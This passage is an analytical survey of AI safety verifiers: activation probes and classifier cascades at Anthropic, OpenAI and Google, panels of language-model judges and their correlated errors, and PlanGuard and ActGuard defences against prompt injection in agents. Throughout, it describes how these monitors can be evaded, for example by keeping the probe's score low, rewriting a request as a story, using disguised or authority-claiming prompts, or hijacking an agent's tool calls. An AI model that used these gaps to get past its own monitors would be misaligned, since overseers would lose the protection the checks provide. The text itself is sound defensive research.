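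The weighting is asymmetric because it depends on whether a score is high or low, not only on its distance from zero. A token with a score of +4 gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a token with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening −4 with almost no penalty, provided it gives a high score once the harm begins. In a harmless exchange of 300 tokens, a single score of +4 among scores of −4 would carry about 91% of the weight, and training would lower it sharply. This matches how the system works, since low scores along the way do no damage but one false alarm cuts off the answer.

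The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attacks from earlier red teaming, all by people whose attempts had not been used as training data. It beat the cascade's small classifier and came close to the main one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. The test was static because nobody had designed those attacks to beat a probe. The researchers also cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens.

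### How separate a probe is

A probe is barely separate from Claude in most of the ways that matter for tampering. It has its own weights, but all its inputs are activations computed with Claude's weights. The attacker's prompt helps determine those activations, so the probe is not protected from untrusted text either. It also has to run alongside the model it checks. Only its authority is clearly separate, since Claude cannot overrule the code that stops the response.

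The arrangement still has advantages. A probe is a weighted sum of Claude's activations, so it cannot follow an instruction to approve something. To fool it, an attacker has to shift those activations while also getting a useful answer from Claude. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than manipulating Claude's output, which is plausible if the attacker sees only a refusal or an answer. An attacker with white-box access could follow the gradients of the model and the probe together, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors.

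Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of verifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the main external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. This is unexpected because the probe depends on the model it checks, so one would expect it to repeat that model's mistakes and add little to an external classifier.

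The probe was trained on a quarter of the same examples, with labels from another external classifier, so training data cannot explain this. A likelier reason is that the probe reads Claude's activations, while both external classifiers are smaller models that must interpret the text themselves. A disguise that confuses one external classifier may well confuse the other. Claude has to work out what a disguised question means before it can answer usefully, so the meaning should be present somewhere in its activations. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe picks up different signals, but they did not test this explanation.

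Separate models can still make the same mistakes, so a builder has to measure how much their mistakes overlap. The models in Jing's test came from different developers and still made mostly the same mistakes. The probe shares almost everything with the model it checks, yet a weighted average of its score and the main external classifier's stopped more of the collected attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers did together. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the result, although equal weights did almost as well.

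### The system of January 2026

The final design puts the probe in front. It scores every exchange as Claude writes, and when the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two scores then go into a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

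Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four systems, with the old pair's compute set to 100.

| System | Model it guarded | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
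| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest achievement is the saving in compute, about 40-fold compared with the exchange classifier. The evidence for greater robustness is much weaker. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. The bounty had also changed since the first two tests, with four new questions, higher rewards for universal attacks and more guidance for participants. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that result should carry no more weight than it did for the cascade, which experts later broke.

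The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the chemical-weapons system of 2025 and a sample of 5,000 conversations. Against the old pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the new system refuses slightly more than the two before it. These rates count every refusal in real traffic, including any that were justified, so they are not quite false positive rates. Even so, 0.05%, or 500 refusals in a million requests, is low enough for a public product.

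About 94.5% of traffic never reaches the external classifier, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past the whole system. The rest of the system therefore depends on the probe, which is the least separate verifier. Builders who copy this design should direct some of their red teaming at the probe alone, which the published bounty tests did not do. They should also test the surrounding software, since Cunningham and colleagues again found that ordinary bugs could act as jailbreaks.

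### Later Claude models

With more capable models, Anthropic expanded what its classifiers cover and changed what happens after they flag a request. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told.

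This changes only the intervention component, but it allows the verifier to be stricter. A false alarm now gives the user a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the company can accept many more false alarms. The classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That upper bound is far above 0.05%, although a session can contain many requests and the classifiers have a much broader scope. A bounty programme of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

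Anthropic was still working on the false alarms when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

### Comparable systems at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage has an easier task. A fast classifier detects only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model that reasons about safety determines which kind of threat the response falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. An attacker may find it harder to hide the topic than the intent, but harmless conversations on these topics, such as biology homework, also go to the second stage.

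OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In higher-risk uses, the system pauses a response when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, and a separate check decides whether to block the response or let it continue (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI trains a new set of probes for each model because activation patterns differ between models. An external classifier largely avoids this retraining because it doesn't depend on the model's internals.

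The company also trains its model to refuse dangerous biology questions, and it keeps this training separate from that of its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". It reports no measurement of whether this worked. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the guarded model on a set of biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its false positive rate was therefore nearly 5% on harmless biology questions, which are too small a share of all traffic to have much effect on an overall average.

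Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, as Google found. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only the prompt. The training prompts were short, but in the test prompts a harmful request sat beside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in the average.

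Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem but raises the risk of false alarms on long texts, which offer more chances for one. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The researchers chose a compromise similar to Anthropic's smoothing. Their probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's published comparison stopped at 20,000 tokens, so it does not show how Anthropic's probe would perform on inputs of this length.

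Google's cascade uses two thresholds where Anthropic's uses one. A very low probe score lets the prompt through, a very high one blocks it, and a language model judges the cases in between. The language model handled about 8% of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model did when it judged every prompt, although the error bars are wide. The selected probe did better than the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on prompts altered by published jailbreak methods, missing 2.4% of them while Flash missed 8.7%. It did worse on prompts that another model had rewritten as stories to hide the request, missing 42% while Flash missed 21%.

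Those stories came from a single rewriting step, because a more elaborate method that kept revising its attacks did not do significantly better. An attacker could therefore get past the probe with one rewrite by a model that could write fiction. Kramár and colleagues accept that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has still put probes of this type into Gemini, where they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model check.

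## Combining the verdicts of several language-model judges

Anthropic and Google trained their classifiers and probes on large sets of labelled examples. A company that rents its chat model from someone else cannot read the model's activations and may have no such examples. It can still use an ordinary language model as the verifier by giving it written instructions. A single judge like this makes many mistakes, so builders often combine the verdicts of several. Combining verdicts helps less when the judges tend to be wrong about the same cases.

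*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type and reports results for its parts as well as the whole, so readers can check how much each judge adds.

### Two analysts and a Judge

Once the chat model has drafted a response, a Safety Analyst assesses whether it contains harmful material. A Task Analyst assesses what the user is trying to do, including whether the request is generative (asking for new content) or regenerative (asking for a translation, summary or other reworking of existing text). A Judge then decides whether to release the response. All the safety policy is in the instructions for these three roles, so a builder can change it by editing text, without retraining anything.

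The analysts work in two rounds. In the first, according to the paper, neither sees the other's reasoning. In the second, each reads the other's assessment and may revise its own. The Judge then reads the whole exchange and is meant to weigh the arguments rather than count votes. It should side with the Safety Analyst if the response gives seriously harmful instructions, and with the Task Analyst if the purpose is clearly educational and the Safety Analyst has flagged only ambiguous wording.

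In the one full transcript that Thota and colleagues publish, a user asks where a film character who is covering up a crime should hide a body. The chat model recommends a lake or river and explains why. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. The Safety Analyst notes the fictional framing but classes the exchange as dangerous content, because the response gives a method and reasons for using it.
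2. The Task Analyst calls the request generative and suspects that the film is a cover story.
3. In round two the Safety Analyst agrees with that classification, and the Task Analyst agrees with the Safety Analyst.
4. The Judge rules the exchange unsafe, and the user never sees the response.

The analysts never disagreed, so this example doesn't show the Judge resolving a conflict. It also contradicts the description of round one, because the Task Analyst's first message begins "Based on the Safety Analyst's evaluation", and its published instructions require it to consider that evaluation. At least in this run, the second opinion was not independent of the first. The Judge's published instructions also omit all the conflict rules described in the paper. Thota and colleagues present these instructions as representative, so the experiments may have used fuller ones, but a builder who copied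 the published ones would get a different system from the one in the paper's main text.

The three agents have separate roles, but in the main experiments they all run on the same model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and so share its weights. Each also receives both the prompt and the response. If an attacker finds wording that misleads Gemini 3 Flash, every judge will therefore read it. The system does have separate authority, because the draft isn't released until there is a verdict.

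### What the division of labour gained

Thota and colleagues tested the system on 18 dataset settings covering jailbreaks, prompt injection, phishing, malicious code and other harmful content. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful cases that the verifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

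The system averaged 0.952, compared with 0.898 for the strongest existing detector on each dataset. A single Gemini 3 Flash judge that had one long set of instructions and reasoned step by step averaged 0.872, worse than the existing detectors. The full system wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and the single judge wrongly flagged 11.6%. These requests were chosen to look suspicious, so neither rate is comparable with the 0.05% of all traffic that Anthropic's system would have refused.

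Another test used the same three agents but varied which texts they could read. The table lists the F1 scores, starting with the threat where reading both texts helped most.

| Threat | Both | Response only | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.934 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.961 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| Malicious code | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| Other harmful content | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.901 |
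| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.956 |

Reading both texts helped in every category, which agrees with Anthropic's experience with the exchange classifier. It helped least with phishing, where the prompt usually reveals the purpose. The large gain on prompt injection should be interpreted more cautiously. These judges read all of the untrusted text, which Claude Code and Chrome withhold from their verifiers so that injected instructions cannot reach them. The injections also came from existing benchmarks and were not written to mislead these judges.

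The full system took 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens per case, compared with 1.43 seconds and 920 tokens for the single reasoning judge, so Thota and colleagues recommend the full system as a second stage for uncertain or high-risk cases. They did not let the single judge use as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. But one result suggests that the structure itself also helps. When Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, fills all three roles, the system's F1 scores average about 0.92, well above Gemini 3 Flash judging alone. If other researchers can reproduce this, dividing the job matters more than the strength of the model, which would be surprising.

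The reported attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret. Thota and colleagues define it as the share of unsafe cases that the verifier allows, which is one minus recall, and give an average of 4.1%. But their comparison of the system with its components gives the system a recall of 0.918, which implies that it allowed 8.2% of unsafe cases. On six of the 18 datasets, the ASR is also exactly one minus the F1 score, which should happen only if precision and recall are equal. A cautious estimate is that between 4% and 8% of static attacks got through.

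### Rules for combining verdicts

A line of ordinary code can combine two analysts' verdicts, so a builder doesn't need a third model to do it. Thota and colleagues compared several rules for combining verdicts, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The last column comes from the adaptive test described below.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Analyst alone | 0.779 | 0.108 | 0.286 |
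| Safety Analyst alone | 0.891 | 0.172 | 0.164 |
| Block if either objects | 0.941 | 0.221 | 0.096 |
| Block only if both object | 0.704 | 0.042 | 0.241 |
| Majority vote | 0.867 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Single reasoning judge | 0.841 | 0.116 | 0.219 |
| One round, then the Judge | 0.889 | 0.078 | 0.112 |
| Two rounds, then the Judge | 0.918 | 0.062 | 0.073 |

Suppose each method receives 1,000 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Blocking when either analyst objects misses 59 harmful exchanges and blocks 221 harmless ones. Blocking only when both object misses 296 harmful exchanges and blocks 42 harmless ones. The full system misses 82 and blocks 62. Compared with the either-objects rule, it misses 23 more harmful exchanges but blocks 159 fewer harmless ones, and most operators of public products would accept that trade.

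Which rule is better depends on what happens after a judge objects. Flagging a request when either judge objects makes sense as the first stage of a cascade, where false alarms do little harm. If an objection leads to a refusal, the same rule would turn away a nurse asking about overdoses or a teacher preparing a phishing lesson more than a fifth of the time.

False alarms also accumulate as judges are added. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a chat model and let any one of them block a request. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless requests in their test, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately.

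### The independence calculation

The usual argument for using several judges is that their miss rates multiply. The Task Analyst misses 22.1% of harmful exchanges and the Safety Analyst misses 10.9%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.4% of harmful exchanges (0.221 × 0.109 = 0.024).

The either-objects rule misses a harmful exchange only when both analysts miss it, so its recall of 0.941 in the table implies a joint miss rate of 0.059, about two and a half times the prediction. Of every 109 harmful exchanges that the Safety Analyst misses, the Task Analyst catches 50, whereas an independent analyst with the same recall would catch 85.

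Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation between the miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the joint miss rate:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. When ρ = 0, the second term is zero and the joint miss rate is the product of the two judges' miss rates. The joint rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because any case that both judges miss is also one that the better judge misses. For the two analysts, the joint rate of 0.059 gives a ρ of about 0.27.

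A builder can improve a pair of judges by reducing the correlation between their misses or by making one judge more accurate. By the same formula, reducing the correlation from 0.27 to 0.17 would lower the joint miss rate from 5.9% to about 4.6%. Improving the Task Analyst so that it misses 15% instead of 22.1% would achieve the same with the correlation unchanged. Builders tend to look for a different model, although a more accurate one might help as much.

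The joint miss rate of 0.059 is uncertain because it doesn't match the recall reported for the both-object rule. That rule misses an exchange when at least one analyst does, so with the same verdicts it should miss 0.221 + 0.109 − 0.059 = 0.271, for a recall of 0.729. The reported recall is 0.704, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.034 and a correlation of only 0.08. The researchers may have collected fresh verdicts for each rule, and language models don't always give the same verdict twice. With either joint miss rate, the analysts miss the same exchanges more often than independent judges would, but how much more often is unclear.

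### How alike language models' mistakes are

Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would by chance. One might expect this when one model plays two roles, but researchers have also found it between different models in every large comparison they have made.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that models will continue to share mistakes as they improve. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because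 it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

The effect on a panel can be severe. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

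effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes hardly helped, because weighting can't produce a correct answer that no judge gave.

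A majority vote can do worse than its best member. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option, so they sometimes outvoted the models that were right.

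For panels of three or more judges, the correlation between each pair is not enough to estimate how often the whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Voting cannot fix these cases, because every model's answer is wrong. Seventeen is a small number, so the exact ratio between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain, but builders who need the panel's failure rate should still count these shared failures directly.

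Much of the correlation between judges' errors may come from the cases rather than the models. Suppose that half the cases are easy and no judge misses them, while two judges each independently miss 20% of the rest. Each judge misses 10% overall, so if their errors were independent across all cases, both would miss the same case 1% of the time. The actual rate is 2% (half of 0.2 × 0.2), only because the same cases are hard for both.

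Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of the cases contributes to correlated failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that it explained most of the correlation between their safeguards, excluding one guard model that blocked nearly everything. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 once they accounted for how easily each harmful request succeeded without any safeguard. They used an old, weakly protected chat model because correlation can't be measured between safeguards that never fail. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and attributed only about 7% of the panel's shortfall to it. Whether difficulty is the cause matters less under attack, because an attacker can choose the hard cases.

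### Different models or different kinds of checker

The obvious remedy is to give each role to a model from a different developer. Thota and colleagues tried other models, but always one at a time, so their results do not show the effect of mixing them. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false factual claims, using linear probes to read each model's judgement. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. The formula leads us to expect a small difference, because about half the joint error comes from the term p₁p₂, which does not depend on correlation.

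Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, got similar results with judges that approve or block an agent's actions. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%. Judges from other developers offered little improvement. Pairing one of the Claude models with a set of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

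Yang converts such figures into the number of independent layers that would have given the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the judges' individual miss rates. Two fully independent judges score 2. The pair of Claude models scores 1.3, and the model paired with the fixed patterns scores about 2.1. Thota and colleagues' analysts score 1.5, using the joint rate of 0.059.

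The two analysts' errors are about as correlated as those of different models that answer the same question, which is quite good for two copies of one model. The reason may be that the analysts answer different questions, one about the user's purpose and the other about the response. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) supports this explanation. It had one model judge whether the same evidence supported a claim under three personas, a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. Changing a model's persona therefore seems to change its errors less than changing the question does.

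Text patterns don't interpret text, so they don't share a language model's misunderstandings and are useful alongside a language-model judge. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier also benefited from using two different mechanisms. Text patterns are a poor replacement for a judge, though, because they missed 53% on a set of cloud-computing actions they had not been written for. Yang's test was also static, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them.

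A builder can find some shared errors without labelled data. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to check the arithmetic to know this. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the shared error rate. The true rate can be much higher, because the test can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. To use this test on safety verdicts, a builder would need pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, and these are harder to write than arithmetic claims.

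### What a second round adds

Discussion between judges can correct mistakes or spread them. In Thota and colleagues' study, the second round corrected mistakes, raising recall from 0.889 to 0.918 and reducing false positives from 7.8% to 6.2%. Further rounds improved accuracy very little and increased delay by a third.

Most other research on discussion between copies of one model is less encouraging. *Hear Both Sides* repeats the finding of *Debate or Vote* (2025) that a simple majority vote can match a full debate. A review of earlier work in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that debate among copies was ineffective and that mixing model families brought the largest gain. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), teams that used one model as planner, executor and verifier were no more accurate than a single agent. Adding a verifier helped only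 when it was better than the planner at planning.

Judges that read each other's views also tend to converge, whether or not those views are right. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had groups of agents exchange scores over five rounds. In most settings, the variance between their scores fell to about half or less, both in mixed groups and in groups built on one model. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) gave six models messages from invented colleagues who had supposedly reached the wrong verdict. The panel's majority vote then flagged every harmless case. The messages had little effect on how many harmful cases the panel missed, so false claims of harm swayed the models far more than false claims of safety.

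The second round reduced false positives for Thota and colleagues' analysts, though it should have increased them if the analysts had behaved like that panel. This is possibly because each analyst had worked on a different question and so had something to tell the others, while most debates give every participant the same question. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has run both kinds of discussion on the same cases.

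The Judge may also contribute something that a vote cannot, since it reads the exchange and can block a response that both analysts allowed. In the adaptive test, the full system let through 7.3% of attacks, while the either-objects rule let through 9.6%. If the analysts' first verdicts were the same in both runs, the discussion or the Judge must have caught some attacks that neither analyst caught alone.

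### The adaptive test

For this test, Thota and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows that there are two analysts and a Judge but cannot see their instructions or messages. They took unsafe prompts from the 18 datasets and had another model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, rewrite each one to appear to have an innocent purpose, such as staff training or security research. This produced 8,413 prompts, each of which a checking model judged to have kept its harmful aim. On a sample of 1,000, the checking model agreed with human reviewers 91.7% of the time, so some of the prompts were probably invalid.

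The attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for the full system and from 12.8% to 21.9% for the single reasoning judge. The researchers then added claims intended to sway the final decision, such as that the request was part of an authorised exercise, which raised the rates to 8.9% and 24.1%. The full system did worst on malicious code, at 11.2%, and on prompt injection, at 10.8%.

Thota and colleagues conclude that their system "degrades more gracefully" than a single judge. This is true in absolute terms, since the system lost 3.2 percentage points and the single judge lost 9.1. In relative terms, the two degraded about equally, because disguise made attacks succeed 1.8 times as often against the full system and 1.7 times as often against the single judge. Splitting the judgement gave the system a better starting point, but there is no sign that it made the system less sensitive to disguise.

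The attack was also mild. GPT-5-Mini wrote one version of each prompt and got a second try only if the checking model rejected the first as invalid. It got no feedback on whether an attack had succeeded, so it could not drop disguises that failed or improve those that nearly worked. A persistent attacker would also try many more times. If each new disguise had an independent 7.3% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts on the same request would succeed about 53% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because attempts are not independent and some requests may fail under every disguise, or higher, because an attacker could learn from failure. Nasr and colleagues' attackers did revise their attempts, which makes theirs a much harder test.

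Blocking only when both analysts object has a reported ASR of 24.1% in this test, while the Task Analyst alone has 28.6%. If the rule were strictly applied to the same verdicts, its ASR would be at least 28.6%, because every attack that the Task Analyst allows also passes the rule. From the other reported rates, it should be 35.4% (0.286 + 0.164 − 0.096 = 0.354). The Task Analyst might have done better in the combined run because it could read the Safety Analyst's view, as its published instructions require, but then the analysts were not giving separate verdicts.

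The full system's recall of 0.918 is also odd, because it implies that the system missed 8.2% of ordinary attacks, more than the 7.3% it missed when the attacks were disguised. This may be partly because a disguised prompt counts as a success only if the chat model writes something harmful, so the chat model's refusals improve the verifier's score. These inconsistencies probably don't explain the threefold gap between the full system and the single judge. They could explain the smaller differences between the combining rules, so a builder choosing between those rules should measure them again on their own traffic.

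## Checking an agent's actions against the user's request

Unlike a chatbot's verifier, the verifier for an agent that reads email or web pages has to determine whether each tool call follows from the user's request or from something the agent has read. It can't judge by the action alone, because a prompt injection can lead to an ordinary action, such as sending a message.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the attack. In function hijacking, the agent calls a tool that the request never implied, such as sending mail when the user wanted a summary. In argument hijacking, the agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as deleting a system folder instead of a temporary one. Argument hijacking is harder to catch because the call looks like the one the user wanted.

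Researchers mostly test defences against both on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent uses simulated email, bank, Slack and travel accounts. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 attack cases. The agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts, so the benchmark can check afterwards whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal was met. Its usual attack is a single hand-written template, so the test is static.

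### PlanGuard: a list of expected actions

PlanGuard decides what the agent should do before any untrusted text can influence the decision. A language model, the planner, receives only the user's instruction *I* and the tool definitions *T*, and lists the actions it expects:

S = P(I, T) = {a₁, …, aₖ}

Each action is a pair a = (t, v), where *t* is a tool and *v* its arguments. The agent meanwhile works on the task as usual, reading whatever it needs. Each time it tries to act, PlanGuard compares the action with the list:

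1. If the same tool with the same arguments is in S, the action goes ahead.
2. If the tool appears nowhere in S, PlanGuard blocks the action.
3. If the tool appears in S with different arguments, another language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

In the third step, a model called the intent verifier receives the user's instruction, the list, the proposed action and the agent's stated reasoning, and returns true or false. PlanGuard needs it because language models don't write arguments consistently. For example, the planner may write "last_week" where the agent writes "lastweek".

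Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on agents that use tools. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks would not hide the effect of the defence. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never succeeded with it. The exact rules alone also stopped every attack, but they blocked 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the intent verifier cut these false positive rates to 0.97% and 3.28%.

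The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. InjecAgent's requests use 17 tools and its attacks use 62, so if the two groups hardly overlap, blocking unlisted tools would stop nearly every attack. The benchmark would then barely test argument hijacking, the case the intent verifier is meant to handle. InjecAgent also examines single steps, whereas a real task needs several. And because S is a set and doesn't record what the agent has already done, an approved payment would pass a second time if a planted message asked for it again.

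Gong and Deng did not test PlanGuard against an adaptive attacker. They argue that one would fail because outside content cannot reach the planner. The planner is protected in this way, but the intent verifier reads arguments that an attacker may have shaped. Gong and Deng reply that an attacker would struggle to fit a persuasive message into an argument, and that tools reject text in fields meant for dates or amounts. But the body of an email can contain any text, and so can the agent's reasoning, which PlanGuard passes to the intent verifier and Anthropic withholds from Claude Code's classifier.

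### ActGuard: an audit before each action

In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can plan a long task in advance. With an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, plans for a whole task matched what the agent did only 10% of the time, while predictions of the next tool were right 66% of the time. Some of the gap is expected because matching a whole task is a much stricter test, but 10% is too low if every departure from the plan is blocked.

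ActGuard therefore predicts one step at a time and treats a wrong prediction as a reason to look closer:

1. When the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools that it expects to use next.
2. At the next step, ActGuard compares the new action with that prediction.
3. It cuts everything the tools have returned so far into short passages and retrieves up to five that are relevant to the action.
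4. A verifier reads those passages and their neighbours, together with the user's request, the action and the earlier tool outputs, and decides which passages are malicious.
5. A separate step replaces the malicious passages with a fixed notice. The agent then chooses again from the cleaned history, and the audit repeats.

If the agent picks a tool outside the prediction, ActGuard measures how far each retrieved passage pushed it there. Let *f* be the tool the agent chose, *g* the most likely of the predicted tools, and *H* the request and history. The score for a passage *s* is:

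Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | H) / P(f | H without s)] − (1/|g|) log [P(g | H) / P(g | H without s)]

Here |f| and |g| are the numbers of tokens in the tools' names, and dividing by them keeps long names from being at a disadvantage. If removing a passage lowers the log-probability of the unexpected tool by 2 per token and raises that of the expected tool by 0.5, the score is 2 − (−0.5) = 2.5. Any passage that scores above zero goes to the verifier. A small separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplies the probabilities.

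If the agent picks an expected tool, ActGuard searches for passages that contain the tool call's arguments, such as an account number or a web address. Without this second search, the attack success rate on one group of tasks rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

The prediction is less protected than PlanGuard's list because the agent may already have read untrusted text in earlier steps. An injection in that text could lead the agent to predict the attacker's tool and then call it. In that case, only the search for arguments could catch the attack.

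### How the choice of verifier matters

Wang and colleagues tested four verifiers on AgentDyn (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. It requires the agent to change its plan as it works, and some of the text the agent reads contains instructions it should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. Wang and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o-mini.

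| Verifier | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR | Flagged passages that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.4% | 51.1% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 24.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.3% | 47.5% | 2.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.0% | 42.7% | 2.3% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.3% | 39.5% | 2.5% | 80.3% |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest ASR of the four verifiers but was the worst to use. About 31% of the passages it flagged were harmless, and masking them removed information that the agent needed. Under attack, the agent completed fewer tasks with this verifier than with no defence. The differences in ASR were small by comparison, with between 9 and 14 of 560 attacks succeeding. GPT-4o-mini was also the only verifier that shared the agent's weights. This did no visible harm here, though the test was static.

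ActGuard's effect on task completion also depends on the agent. When the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 5.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence. ActGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 70% to 60%. That is a large drop for a small improvement in security, because the model already resisted most of the benchmark's attacks.

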